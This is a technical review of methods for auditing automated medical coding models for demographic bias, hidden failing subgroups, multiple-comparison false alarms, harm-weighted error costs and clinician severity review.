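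The audit by Young and Matthews is the most careful of the three. It covered 24 configurations of 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers tested each configuration on six cases written for the study, and most of them on another 50 written by a clinician. They compared the answers for each patient with those for a White man who had the same symptoms. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Changing the patient's identity altered an answer more often than rerunning the same text did, but by a median of only half a percentage point.

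This is good evidence that any effect on pain ratings was small. On the clinician's cases, every difference was demonstrably within about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The opioid results were less precise, and the first part of the study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. A narrower correction within each model left six significant differences, and in all six, Black patients received a higher pain rating or more opioids than White men.

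An automated coder could still behave differently from these models, which rated pain or chose from a few treatments. A coder selects from thousands of codes and may have learned from one hospital's records. Results also varied between the models. The share of responses that recommended the high opioid dose for the same White man ranged from 6% to 93%, so a reassuring result for one model is weak evidence about another.

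### Subtracting the effect of age and sex

Zhang and Wang's 2024 method, DECI, tries to remove the dependence from a coder instead of measuring it. They argue that a classifier can learn a shortcut from age to atrial fibrillation because the two often occur together in the training notes. DECI calculates three scores for each code. Z_K comes from the note and the demographic details together. Z_D comes from the demographic details alone. Z_E represents irrelevant specialist knowledge, which the method simulates by giving equal weight to several small networks that stand for hospital departments. It then combines them:

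Z_f = σ(Z_K + Z_D + Z_E) − σ(Z_D + Z_E)

Here σ is the sigmoid function. The first term uses everything, and the second uses only the parts that Zhang and Wang consider biased. Another sigmoid turns Z_f into the final score.

The subtraction does not do quite what its description suggests. Because σ is strictly increasing, Z_f is positive exactly when Z_K is positive. At a threshold of 0.5, the model therefore assigns a code whenever Z_K is above zero, as it would without the subtraction, and Z_K still contains the patient's age. Any improvement at that threshold must come from how the method changes training.

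At other thresholds, the formula can reverse the bias. Suppose, leaving Z_E out, that two notes support a code equally, with Z_K = 2. The older patient has Z_D = 1.5 and the younger one has Z_D = −1.5. The values of Z_f are then 0.15 and 0.44, and the final scores are 0.54 and 0.61. At a threshold of 0.55, only the younger patient gets the code.

Zhang and Wang added DECI to six existing classifiers and reported overall accuracy. For the strongest classifier, tested on the 50 most common MIMIC-III codes, macro-F1 rose from 67.4% to 67.8% and micro-F1 stayed at 71.7%. Without DECI's demographic part, macro-F1 was 67.6%, so that part contributed 0.2 points. Zhang and Wang did not report error rates by age or sex, or edit any notes to see whether the codes changed.

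Zhang and Wang's claim to have reduced demographic bias therefore rests on small gains in overall scores and one example. In that example, an 84-year-old woman had surgery for a ruptured aortic aneurysm, and the original classifier assigned atrial fibrillation, which was not among her reference codes. Subtracting the demographic effect alone did not remove the code. DECI also had to subtract the effect of irrelevant specialists, so the example only weakly illustrates a classifier using age as a shortcut. Zhang and Wang could have tested this explanation directly by changing her age to 54 and her date of birth to match, then rerunning the original classifier.

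## Finding failing groups that nobody named in advance

A table of error rates by age, sex, ethnicity and insurance can only reveal failures that correlate with those attributes. Suppose one ward writes its discharge summaries in a template full of abbreviations, and an automated coder misses 70% of the reference codes on those notes but 30% on all others. If the ward supplies 200 of 10,000 notes and its patients are typical of the hospital, every row of the table will show a false negative rate of about 31%. The table can also miss failures confined to a rare combination of illnesses or one doctor's way of writing.

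Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, searched for failing groups without naming them in advance. They tested a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, not a medical coder. They described 60,998 hospital stays by 91 features, most of them illnesses. The model's area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.986 overall but 0.81 for the 562 patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. Nine of the 13 failing groups they report combine two or more features. In some of these, the extra feature barely narrows the group. For example, 1,095 of the 1,137 patients with acute respiratory failure are still included after those with bronchitis are removed. Adding anaemia to sepsis made more difference, with an AUC of 0.91 for patients with sepsis and 0.85 for those who also had anaemia.

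### FairLens

Panigutti, Perotti and colleagues (2020), in *FairLens*, proposed a procedure for searching combinations of patient attributes. They designed it for models that take a patient's past ICD codes as input and predict the diagnoses at the next visit. An automated medical coder reads a note instead, so using FairLens on one is an adaptation. The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the patients into groups by every combination of the chosen attributes.
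2. Score each group by comparing how often the model predicts each code with how often the code appears in the reference. The score is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one distribution has to shift to match the other.
3. Rank the groups from worst to best.
4. In a badly ranked group, subtract each code's reference frequency from its predicted frequency to find the codes that the model over-predicts and under-predicts most.
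5. For one of those codes, use a separate explanation method to find which past codes drive the errors.

As a demonstration, Panigutti and colleagues trained Doctor AI, a neural network that predicts future diagnoses, on MIMIC-IV and audited it on 9,662 other patients. They grouped these patients by sex, ethnicity, age and insurance, which produced 432 groups. The worst-ranked group was Black men aged 15 to 25 on Medicaid, for whom the model over-predicted mood disorders and under-predicted schizophrenia. That group had only 16 members, and the next three in the ranking had 34, 52 and 85.

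Small groups often get extreme scores by chance. The journal version of *FairLens* (Panigutti, Perotti and colleagues, 2021) added a check for this. The researchers drew 1,000 random samples of each group size and flagged groups that scored worse than 95% of the samples of their size. One flagged group was Asian patients over 65, with 286 visits, for whom the model under-predicted heart valve disorders. They then looked for an explanation of 19 missed cases. For 13, the explanation was that the patient had no diagnosis of atrial fibrillation at the last visit. This is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same was true of patients whose valve disorder the model predicted correctly. The explanation for another five combined eleven conditions, including a rare lymphoma of the skin and a history of breast cancer, and five patients are unlikely to have shared all eleven.

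The 95% limit also applies to each group separately, so about 17 of the 340 groups in the journal version would exceed it by chance. The results for insurance differ between the two versions. In the first, the model seemed to do worse on Medicaid patients than on Medicare patients, but in the second, a retrained model did worst on Medicare patients and best on Medicaid patients.

Panigutti and colleagues also tested whether FairLens could detect a bias they had created. They removed 90% of the patients with "other" insurance from the training data, and this insurance type moved from second to first place in the disparity ranking, while the model's overall recall barely changed. However, this also removed nearly all the children under 15, and children then had some of the highest disparity scores. The test therefore shows that FairLens can detect missing training data, but not that it can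 identify which attribute is responsible.

FairLens's scoring step should change for audits of medical coders, because it can miss errors that leave a code's overall frequency unchanged. Suppose 20 of 100 patients have a valve disorder, and the model assigns the valve disorder code to 20 of the other 80 instead. The predicted and reference frequencies are equal, so the code adds nothing to the disparity score, although the model is wrong about 40 patients. False negative rates and precision would expose the failure. The explanation step also has to point to words in the note instead of past codes. The journal version's supplement applies FairLens to a model that assigns ICD-9 codes from clinical notes, using a different explanation method but the same scoring.

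FairLens can find the ward's template only if the auditor adds the template to the list of attributes. A coding audit should therefore include whatever the hospital records about each note, such as its ward, length and author's specialty. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) can search attributes such as age and note length without the auditor first dividing them into bands.

### Clustering the errors

Slice discovery looks for failing groups without relying on recorded attributes. A slice is a set of examples that share a property, such as notes written in the same template. A language model converts each note into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar notes. The auditor clusters the notes by their embeddings and the coder's errors, then reads the notes in each high-error cluster to work out what they have in common.

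Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, developed one of the best-known methods, for images and medical signals. They assume that each cluster j has its own typical embeddings z, reference labels y and predictions ŷ, and they choose the clusters that maximise:

Σ_i log Σ_j P(j) × P(z_i | j) × P(y_i | j)^γ × P(ŷ_i | j)^γ

A high γ favours clusters whose members share the same kind of error, and a low γ favours clusters whose members have similar content. Across 1,235 tests with a known failing slice, Domino identified the slice in 36%, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. Because Domino missed nearly two-thirds of the known failing slices, finding no failing clusters is weak evidence that a model has none.

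The auditor also has to choose an embedding, which can be the audited model's own internal representation or a general-purpose one. On everyday photographs, the model's own representation found known slices nearly 15 percentage points less accurately than general-purpose embeddings did, but it did much better when the classifier had learned to rely on a misleading cue. A coder that ignores the difference between two templates may represent their notes alike, and then clustering its internal representation won't separate them. It makes sense to try both kinds of embedding.

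For text, *AIA²* (2026) joins each example's embedding to the model's prediction scores and clusters the combined list:

u_i = [z_i, α × p_i]

Here p_i can hold a separate score for every label, as a medical coder's output does, and α sets how much weight the predictions get. The method clusters training examples. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) points out that deep models often fit their training data almost perfectly, so mistakes there are a poor guide to performance on new data. An auditor should cluster held-out notes instead. With thousands of codes, a failure on one would barely affect the clusters, so clustering the notes separately for each important code may work better.

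People can easily draw the wrong conclusion from reading a cluster. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 computer science students groups of images on which an object detector had done badly and asked them to describe where it failed. The researchers then tested the descriptions on other images, counting a description as correct if the detector's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on matching images than on the object in general.

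| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot, another clustering method | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of a cluster's 20 images were no more likely to be correct than the rest. Three students saw each cluster, and all three agreed on a description for only a quarter of the clusters.

A cluster can mislead because the method selects for errors. Suppose 1,000 notes mention dialysis and the coder misses the kidney disease code on 300 of them, the same 30% rate as on other notes that need the code. A cluster of 20 of those 300 notes would look like evidence that dialysis causes the misses. To test this, the auditor has to find all the notes that mention dialysis, including those the coder got right.

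Checking by hand which examples belong to a failing group takes time. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, reduced the work by asking a person to label only the examples whose membership was most uncertain. On errors in detecting toxic comments, this gave competitive accuracy for several groups with 2% to 10% of the labels. Nobody appears to have tested the method on automated medical coders.

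### Features learned from a coding model

Another way to generate candidate groups is to look at the concepts a coder has learned. Wu, Wu and Sun (2024), in *Beyond Label Attention*, did this with the classifier PLM-ICD on MIMIC-III. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each token's embedding x as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ Σ_i f_i h_i

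Each feature has a fixed direction h_i in the embedding space, and f_i measures how strongly the feature is present. Most f_i are zero for any one token. One feature was active only on tokens related to depression. To see what a feature does, Wu and colleagues subtracted f_i h_i from the embedding and recorded which codes became less likely.

The dictionary helped explain why PLM-ICD gave a lot of weight to the word "and" when it assigned a code for postoperative wound infection. The embedding of "and" also carried a feature for wounds failing to heal, presumably picked up from the surrounding words. Across stop words that received high weight, the features pointed to the right code 91% of the time, compared with 37% for a random dictionary. The 91% may overstate the features' accuracy, because a feature counted as correct if the right code was anywhere in its top ten.

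People found the features harder to interpret. Two medical experts saw four tokens from one feature and one unrelated token, each in context, and had to pick the odd one out. They succeeded on 49% to 56% of the features, depending on how the autoencoder was trained. Guessing would give 20%, but the experts scored 44% on features from a random dictionary. The features also tended to represent broader concepts than individual ICD codes, so they may miss a failure confined to one code.

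Wu and colleagues were studying explanations and did not compare error rates. An auditor could adapt their method by treating the notes on which a feature is active as a candidate group and comparing the coder's false negative rate on those notes with its rate on the rest. If the coder missed many codes on notes where a feature for abbreviated drug lists was active, the auditor would have a group to investigate that a demographic table could not reveal.

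*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders for medical document search and found that their features carried over to data outside the training domain, which would help an auditor use the same features at several hospitals. *Glyph* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to scans, reports and laboratory results. It warns that standard versions tend to learn narrow features and miss broader concepts. In an audit, this could split one failing group into many pieces, each too small to test.

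### Groups that look bad by chance

All these searches produce many candidates, which increases the number of false alarms. With 200 candidate groups and a one-sided test at the 5% level, about ten will appear to have high error rates by chance. Testing the roughly 6,100 active features in Wu and colleagues' dictionary at the same level would give around 300 false alarms.

The group with the highest measured error rate also looks worse than it is. Suppose the underlying false negative rate is 30% in all 200 groups, and each group has 100 reference codes. The highest measured rate will typically be about 43%, so an auditor who reported that group would describe a gap of 13 percentage points that doesn't exist.

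To guard against false alarms, the auditor splits the data in half. They search one half, the discovery set, freely and write down a short list of suspect groups, then test only those groups on the other half, the confirmation set. If the list consists of ten false alarms, testing each at the 5% level on the confirmation set leaves an average of 0.5. A Bonferroni correction for the ten tests lowers that average to 0.05.

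Splitting the data reduces power somewhat. If one of the 200 groups has a real false negative rate of 45%, with 100 reference codes in each half, it has roughly a 70% chance of being flagged by both tests. Testing all 200 groups once on the full data with a Bonferroni correction would raise that chance to about 85%. Correction alone can therefore be better when the list of groups is fixed in advance. It doesn't work when a clustering method has used the errors to form the groups, because nobody can count how many other groups the method could have formed.

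Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tested a version of this split on a language model answering questions about documents, a non-clinical task. They first compared each property of the questions with decoys made by shuffling its yes/no labels among the questions. On one benchmark, error rates for questions with and without one property differed by 36 points in the discovery set but only 5 points in the confirmation set.

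They also measured how often the decoy method reports a pattern when none exists. With 41 candidate properties and 100 decoys, at least one property passed the discovery stage in 23% of simulations, and at least one also passed confirmation in 8.5%. With the same confirmation step, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure reported a false pattern in 1.4%. The audits had only 115 to 160 questions each, and at those sizes the decoy method confirmed a real 15-point difference less than 10% of the time.

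The hospital study by Subbaswamy and colleagues shows why a test on new patients is useful even after a correction for multiple comparisons. They kept only groups that scored significantly below 0.944, the score of a simpler model. One group's 95% interval ran from 0.90 to 0.95, which includes 0.944, yet its corrected p-value was reportedly below 0.0001. The test probably treated 100 bootstrap resamples as 100 independent measurements, which would make the p-values far too small. This hardly matters for the worst groups, which fall far below the threshold, but the borderline groups need confirming on new patients.

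In a coding audit, all of a patient's notes should go into the same half of the data, so that a mistake repeated across one patient's notes doesn't count as confirmation. Testing on notes from a later year or another hospital is stricter, because it also checks whether the problem persists beyond the original data.

### From a group to a finding

The auditor has to describe each failing group in words that someone else could apply without seeing the coder's output, such as "discharge summaries in the ward's short template", because a hospital can't use a cluster number or a feature number. A reader then uses the description to find every matching note in the confirmation set, and the auditor compares the error rate on those notes with the rate on the rest. The report should give the number of notes and patients, the codes affected, and whether the coder misses codes or adds false ones.

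The next step is to test the cause. In the ward example, the auditor could spell out the abbreviations in 50 of the notes, change nothing else, and rerun the coder. If the false negative rate fell from 70% to 35%, the abbreviations would explain most of the problem. If it stayed near 70%, the cause might be the order of the sections or the kind of patient the ward treats.

The auditor should also check who the patients are, because a failure tied to a template can create a disparity between groups. Suppose 10% of Medicaid patients' notes use the template, compared with 1% of other patients' notes. The false negative rates would be 34% and 30.4%, even though the coder misses codes equally often in both groups when their notes use the same template. A demographic table would show the gap of 3.6 percentage points, but not that changing one ward's template could close it.

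Who has to act depends on the cause. The ward can change its template, the developer can add similar notes to the training data, and the hospital can send these notes to a human coder in the meantime. More data can help considerably. When Subbaswamy and colleagues added training examples from the group on which their model performed worst, it improved on that group and overall.

Fixing a classifier's errors on one group can also reduce its errors on overlapping groups. *HiBug2* (2025) reports that an image classifier did badly on sitting white teddy bears, and concludes that fixing one such group may improve performance on related ones. If an audit of a medical coder confirms six overlapping failing groups, the developer should fix the largest first and then retest the other five, since some may no longer need a separate fix.

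## Which coding mistakes do harm

F1 gives every mistake the same weight. A false HIV code lowers the score as much as a false constipation code, although a false HIV diagnosis could do the patient far more harm. To decide which failures to fix first, an auditor has to trace what happens after a model assigns a wrong code or omits a correct one.

### Routes from a wrong code to harm

Over-coding and under-coding often hurt different people:

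| Route | Mistake | Who bears the harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false diagnosis stays in the record | Over-coding | The patient | Documented, for an AI-written summary |
| Later clinicians or a disease registry miss a condition | Under-coding | The patient, and people who rely on the registry | Plausible |
| Disease statistics are wrong | Both | Patients whose services depend on the counts | Missing codes documented, for human coders; effect on services plausible |
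| The bill is too high | Over-coding | Insurers, taxpayers, and patients who pay a share | Documented, for human coders |
| The bill is too low | Under-coding | The hospital | Estimated, for human coders |
| The insurer refuses the claim | Both | The hospital, or the patient who gets the bill | Plausible |

A route counts as documented if a study or news report describes actual cases, and as plausible if the mechanism is clear but only argument supports it. Researchers may well have documented some of the plausible routes elsewhere. None of the evidence in the table involves an automated medical coder.

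*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a London patient who was invited to a diabetes screening although he did not have diabetes. An AI tool called Annie had written a summary in his record that said he had diabetes and suspected heart disease, and that included a made-up hospital address. A nurse questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test. Annie wrote a summary rather than a code, but a false diabetes code could lead to the same invitation at any clinic that selects patients by code. A false code for alcohol dependence could do more harm, since it might change how staff treat the patient and no simple blood test would disprove it.

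A missing diagnosis is harder to notice than a false one, which a patient can spot in a letter. If diabetes is missing from the coded list, a doctor may prescribe a drug that raises the patient's blood sugar.

Missed codes and wrongly added codes can cancel out in statistics. A hospital that misses 100 diabetics and wrongly codes 100 other patients as diabetic reports the right total but has 200 wrong records. If the missed codes are mainly in one patient group, the disease will look rarer in that group than it is. Missed codes are well documented, for example in the Danish records that Edin and colleagues checked.

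How much a mistake changes the bill depends partly on the code's place in the list. Gan and colleagues point out that the primary diagnosis usually has the most influence on the payment group, and they warn that authorities may treat some coding errors as fraud. Payment rules also affect how much people code. Shing and colleagues cite evidence that private Medicare plans, which earn more for sicker members, record more illness than traditional Medicare does. In *A retrospective analysis using comorbidity detecting algorithmic software*, Gabel, Gal and colleagues (2024) cite a federal review from the 1980s in which coding errors often favoured the hospital.

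### Omitted codes at UCLA

In their own study, Gabel and colleagues looked for bills that were too low. The study covered 34,104 admissions to University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) hospitals in 2019, all coded by people. They wrote rules to detect 18 conditions from test results, prescriptions, nursing records and similar data. Two positive blood cultures, for example, counted as bacteraemia. When an admission met a rule but had none of the matching ICD codes, the software flagged an omission. It also checked whether the condition could have moved the stay to a higher severity level.

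The software found omissions in 11,520 admissions, about a third, but flagged only 1,990 for a higher payment. Most omissions therefore did not change the bill. Coders had left out low blood sodium in 6,091 of the 9,772 admissions that met the rule, and the software proposed a higher payment in 431 of those. Gabel and colleagues put the total lost revenue at $22.7 million.

That estimate is probably too high. For pancreatitis, the software flagged 69 admissions for a higher payment, but only 45 lacked a pancreatitis code, so at least 24 of the flagged admissions already had one. Pancreatitis was probably the main reason for those stays, and a principal diagnosis does not count as its own complication. The rules also detect disease without checking whether it was documented, so coders may have been right to omit some of the flagged codes.

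Gabel and colleagues conclude that the omissions showed no significant disparities between patient groups. Their counts give these shares of admissions with an uncoded condition:

| Attribute | Lowest share | Highest share | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women, 26.4% | Men, 33.4% | 0.168 |
| Age | 18–35, 21.7% | 65–78, 34.1% | 0.219 |
| Insurance | Private, 24.5% | Medicare, 35.1% | 0.243 |
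| Race or ethnicity | Non-Hispanic White, 28.2% | Other Hispanic, 32.6% | 0.085 |

The standardised difference measures how much the mix of patients differs between admissions with and without an omission. Gabel and colleagues treated anything up to 0.4 as small, so even a gap of 12 percentage points between age groups counted as small. "No significant disparities" therefore means that the gaps fell below this generous limit. Most of the differences were still statistically significant (p < 0.001), which is unsurprising with so many admissions, so chance is unlikely to explain them.

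The gaps do not show that coders neglect older patients or men either. Each share is a percentage of all admissions, including those of patients with none of the 18 conditions. Suppose 80% of older patients and 50% of younger ones have one of the conditions, and coders omit it 30% of the time in both groups. The shares would be 24% and 15%, even though the coders were equally careful with both groups. An audit needs the omission rate among patients who have each condition, broken down by group, which the paper does not report.

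The study also could not detect over-coding. Of the 5,444 admissions with a heart failure code, 4,374 did not meet the heart failure rule. The rule may have been too strict, or some of those patients may not have had heart failure. An auditor who used such software to check an automated coder would find only the codes the coder left out.

### Weighting mistakes by their cost

To make serious mistakes count for more, an auditor can give each code j two costs: a_j for missing it and b_j for adding it falsely. The harm-weighted error is the total:

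H = Σ_j (a_j × FN_j + b_j × FP_j)

If every cost is 1, H is just the number of errors.

Suppose two models code the same 100 notes, which have 500 reference codes. Each model finds 480 of them and adds 20 false ones, so both have a micro-F1 of 0.96. Model A assigns an unspecified heart failure code to 20 notes that require a more specific one. Model B omits the code for documented diabetes from 20 notes and adds an unsupported code for alcohol dependence to each.

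Three sets of invented costs give different results:

| Mistake | Equal costs | Patient costs | Payment costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing the specific heart failure code | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Adding the unspecified heart failure code | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Missing diabetes | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Adding alcohol dependence | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| **Total for Model A** | 40 | 40 | 220 |
| **Total for Model B** | 40 | 600 | 40 |

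The payment costs rest on the assumption that only the specific heart failure code raises the hospital's payment. Model A has a much higher payment cost, while Model B has a much higher patient-harm score. Even if Model B made mistakes on only two notes, which would raise its F1 to 0.996, its patient-harm score would be 60, above Model A's 40.

Gaps between groups can reverse in the same way. Suppose a third model codes 100 notes from older patients and 100 from younger ones. It confuses the two heart failure codes on 40 of the older patients' notes, for 80 errors. On the younger patients' notes, it misses diabetes ten times and falsely adds alcohol dependence ten times, for 20 errors. If all errors are weighted equally, the older group has the higher error, at 0.8 per note against 0.2. Weighting errors by their harm to patients reverses the gap, giving 3.0 per note for the younger group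 and 0.8 for the older.

Nobody can say exactly how many times worse a false alcohol diagnosis is than an imprecise heart failure code, but the auditor can report the ratio at which the two groups fare equally badly. If each heart failure error has a weight of 1 and each of the other errors has a weight of w, the younger group fares worse whenever w is above 4. Readers who disagree about whether w should be 10 or 20 can therefore still agree on which group fares worse.

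A group's total harm also depends on how ill its patients are. Suppose a model misses 20% of heart failure cases in both groups, and each miss has a harm weight of 10. The harm per note is 0.4 in a group where 20% of patients have heart failure, and 0.1 in a group where 5% have it. The first group does bear more harm, but the model finds heart failure equally well in both, so the auditor should also report the false negative rate for each serious code.

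### Who should set the costs

Developers often judge how bad an error is from the point of view of the person using the software. *Deep Label-Wise Attentive Temporal Convolutional Networks Improve Medical Coding* (2026) argues that high recall is more valuable than high precision in clinical settings, because searching for a missing code can take much more effort than discarding a wrong one. That may be true for a coder who checks every suggestion, but it doesn't account for the patient whose record ends up with a false diagnosis because the coder missed the error.

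Weighting coding errors by lost revenue counts some patients more than others. Gabel and colleagues valued one unit of DRG weight at $20,000 for private insurance, $10,000 for Medicare and $7,500 for Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid programme for people on low incomes. A hospital that ranked its coding errors this way would count the same omission 2.7 times as heavily for a privately insured patient as for a Medi-Cal patient. In the study, Medi-Cal patients accounted for 25% of the missing DRG weight but only 14% of the missing revenue.

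Researchers can also choose weights for statistical reasons. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems that give medical advice, a different task from coding. It weighted mild, moderate and severe errors at 1, 8 and 24 because slightly different weights would have ranked the systems in nearly the same order. A stable ranking is useful, but it does not show that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. The ratings also left out financial harm, which a coding audit has to include.

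The people who decide how much weight each type of error gets should include those affected by the errors. Clinicians can judge what a missing condition might do to later care, coders know which mistakes change a bill, and patients know what it is like to live with a false psychiatric diagnosis. Public health staff can judge how errors affect health statistics. The group should agree on the weights before anyone sees the results, and keep patient harm and financial harm in separate totals. The auditor should also list the most serious errors individually, because in any weighted sum enough trivial improvements can offset a false HIV diagnosis.

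### Thresholds based on costs

Costs can also set a separate threshold for each code. Suppose a classifier gives a code a score p that is an accurate probability. Assigning the code has an expected cost of (1 − p) × b, and leaving it out has an expected cost of p × a. Assigning it is the cheaper choice when p is at least:

t_j = b_j / (a_j + b_j)

If missing diabetes has a harm weight of 10 and falsely adding it has a weight of 5, the threshold is 0.33. The 70-year-old woman in the earlier example had a diabetes score of 0.41, so the model would assign her the code it omitted when the threshold was 0.45. If missing alcohol dependence has a weight of 5 and falsely adding it has a weight of 20, the threshold is 0.80.

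By the same formula, a rare code with an accurate score of 5% is worth assigning only if missing it is at least 19 times as harmful as adding it falsely. That might hold for a dangerous drug reaction, but probably not for most rare codes.

Where human coders are available, the model can send them the uncertain cases. Suppose a human check carries a penalty of 2 and always gives the right answer. For alcohol dependence, the policy with the lowest expected penalty is to omit the code below a score of 0.4, assign it above 0.9, and send the cases in between to a human coder.

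The method depends on accurate scores, and scores trained on incomplete codes are too low. Suppose coders record diabetes for only 60 of every 100 patients in a group who have it, and miss the rest at random. A classifier whose scores match how often coders assign the code will then give 0.24 to a patient whose true probability of diabetes is 0.40. That patient should get the code, but the score is below the threshold of 0.33. If coders record diabetes more completely in another group, the same threshold will miss fewer of that group's diabetic patients.

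If a hospital counted only its own revenue as the cost of an error, the formula would lead to upcoding. Suppose the hospital expected a false heart failure code, worth about $3,695 in the earlier example, to cost it $500 on average in repayments and penalties. The threshold would be 0.12, and the model would assign the code to some patients for whom it had an 88% chance of being wrong. An auditor should ask how the developer chose each threshold, and look most closely at low thresholds on codes that raise payment.

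### Attempts to grade severity

Researchers usually sort coding errors by type. Ghaffari and colleagues note that 68% of the mismatches they found are of types that suggest a change to the system's instructions, such as asking for stronger evidence to prevent over-coding. Sorting by type helps a developer decide what to change, but it doesn't show how harmful an error is, since a false HIV code and a false constipation code both count as over-coding.

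Yu (2025), in *Hybrid-Code v2*, went further and graded errors as critical, major or minor. In the Hybrid-Code system, a language model proposes codes and a set of rules checks them. Yu compared it with four other methods:

| Method | False positives | False negatives | Critical | Major | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid-Code v2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| ClinicalBERT | 5 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
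| BioBERT | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Hand-written rules | 8 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

These counts cannot cover the whole test. Yu tested 5,000 notes with at least five reference codes each, or at least 25,000 codes in total. At the reported recall of 82% and precision of 88%, Hybrid-Code must have missed at least 4,500 codes and added about 2,800 false ones. The table lists only seven errors, and Yu does not explain how they were selected. Two of the seven (29%) are critical, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 4% to 71%.

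The paper does not define the three grades either. An automated process sorted the errors, and Yu acknowledges that clinical coders did not evaluate the results. In three of the five rows, the number of minor errors equals the number of false positives. This could be a coincidence, but it would also happen if the process graded most misses as critical or major and most false positives, including a false HIV diagnosis, as minor.

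Yu's main safety claim is that Hybrid-Code never assigns a code that does not exist. Between 9% and 18% of the codes GPT-4 assigned did not exist, depending on its settings. But billing software can easily reject a code that is not in the ICD. Valid codes for diseases the patient does not have are much harder to catch, and Hybrid-Code still produces them.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe one error in more detail in *MedProbeBench*. They asked AI systems to write clinical guidelines for 50 types of tumour, including a rare benign tumour of fatty tissue. That guideline had to include the tumour's code from ICD-O, the classification for tumours. The digit after the slash in an ICD-O code gives the tumour's behaviour, with 0 for benign and 1 for borderline. GPT-4.1 gave 8854/1, which marks the tumour as borderline. The paper prints the correct code as 3857/0, probably a misprint for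 8857/0.

Liu and colleagues call such errors particularly high-stakes because they affect cancer registries and disease statistics. Their example does not demonstrate that harm, because GPT-4.1 was writing a guideline rather than coding a patient's note, and no registry received the code. Such an error could change a registry's figures only if the registry records borderline tumours of this kind.

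How similar two codes look is an unreliable guide to how serious it is to confuse them. Gan and colleagues recommend measures that use the ICD hierarchy, so that a near miss is penalised less than a code from another chapter. That works well for K59.00 and K59.09, which are both codes for constipation. But in ICD-O, changing only the last digit can change the recorded tumour from benign to borderline or malignant.

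### How clinicians can review errors

Reviewers cannot grade thousands of errors by hand, so the auditor needs a sample. The auditor first uses a fixed list of serious codes to roughly separate errors that are probably severe from the rest. Reviewers then grade most of the probably severe errors and a random share of the others. The sample should include enough cases from each patient group and enough of both over-coding and under-coding.

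Reviewing only the errors that first look severe can miss many severe ones. Suppose the first sort marks 200 of 5,000 errors as severe. The reviewers check all 200 and confirm 120. They also check 240 of the other 4,800, or one in 20, and find that six are severe. Each of those six represents 20 errors, so an estimated 120 severe errors first looked minor, which brings the estimated total to 240. The estimate of 120 is rough, with a 95% interval from about 45 to 260.

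The sample should also include whole notes chosen at random, for reviewers to code from scratch. Otherwise the review will miss conditions that both the model and the original coder overlooked.

Reviewers should not know whether a code came from the model or from a person, or how their colleagues rated it. In Shing and colleagues' audit, two clinical coders saw both teams' codes for each note side by side. An auditor testing an automated coder can mix the model's codes with the human ones and hide which is which. The auditor can often hide the patient's ethnicity too, but reviewers usually need age and sex to judge a diagnosis.

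A reviewer first decides whether each code is defensible, since a defensible disagreement is not an error. If the code is not defensible, the reviewer records what the mistake could lead to, who would be harmed, and how severely, using written definitions of severity with examples. Coders are better placed to judge whether a code is defensible, and clinicians to assess the possible harm.

At least two people should rate each error, because severity is a matter of judgement. Their raw agreement can look better than it is. Suppose two reviewers each call 10 of 100 errors severe but agree on only four of those. They agree on 88 errors overall, because both call 84 not severe. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

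κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement, here 0.88, and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, here 0.82. Kappa is only 0.33, so the definition of "severe" probably needs work before the main review begins.

The medical-advice study shows how a loose definition of agreement can hide this problem. Three physicians, blind to each other's ratings, scored each possible action from 1 to 9. For actions a doctor should take, 7 meant that omitting the action would do mild harm, 8 moderate harm and 9 severe harm. Wu and colleagues counted ratings as concordant if they fell within a three-point range, and found 95.5% concordance. By that rule, three physicians agreed even if one rated the harm mild, one moderate and one severe. Concordance was 84% under a stricter rule, which required at least two identical ratings and a third no more than a point away.

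The auditor also needs a rule for settling disagreements between reviewers. Wu and colleagues called an error severe only if all three physicians did, which reduces false alarms but misses some severe errors. If each reviewer independently recognises a severe error 80% of the time, requiring all three to agree will catch only 51% of severe errors, while requiring at least two will catch 90%. Reporting the count under both rules would show how much the result depends on the rule.

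Reviewers can judge only the possible effects of a mistake. The auditor can look for actual effects by taking a sample of false and missing codes and checking the patients' later notes, letters and bills.

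## Auditing coding systems after they are deployed

An auditor can run all the tests described so far on stored notes, before any hospital uses the model. Once a hospital uses it, the notes, the codes and even the reference labels begin to change, partly because of the model. Some systems now aim to work without a human coder. *AKASA Launches Autonomous Mid-Cycle AI for Inpatient Coding and CDI* (Pennic, 2026) describes a US product launched in October 2026 that automates inpatient coding in under 90 seconds.

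### New sites and new versions

A new hospital brings different patients, note templates and coding style, so each site needs its own test on local notes.

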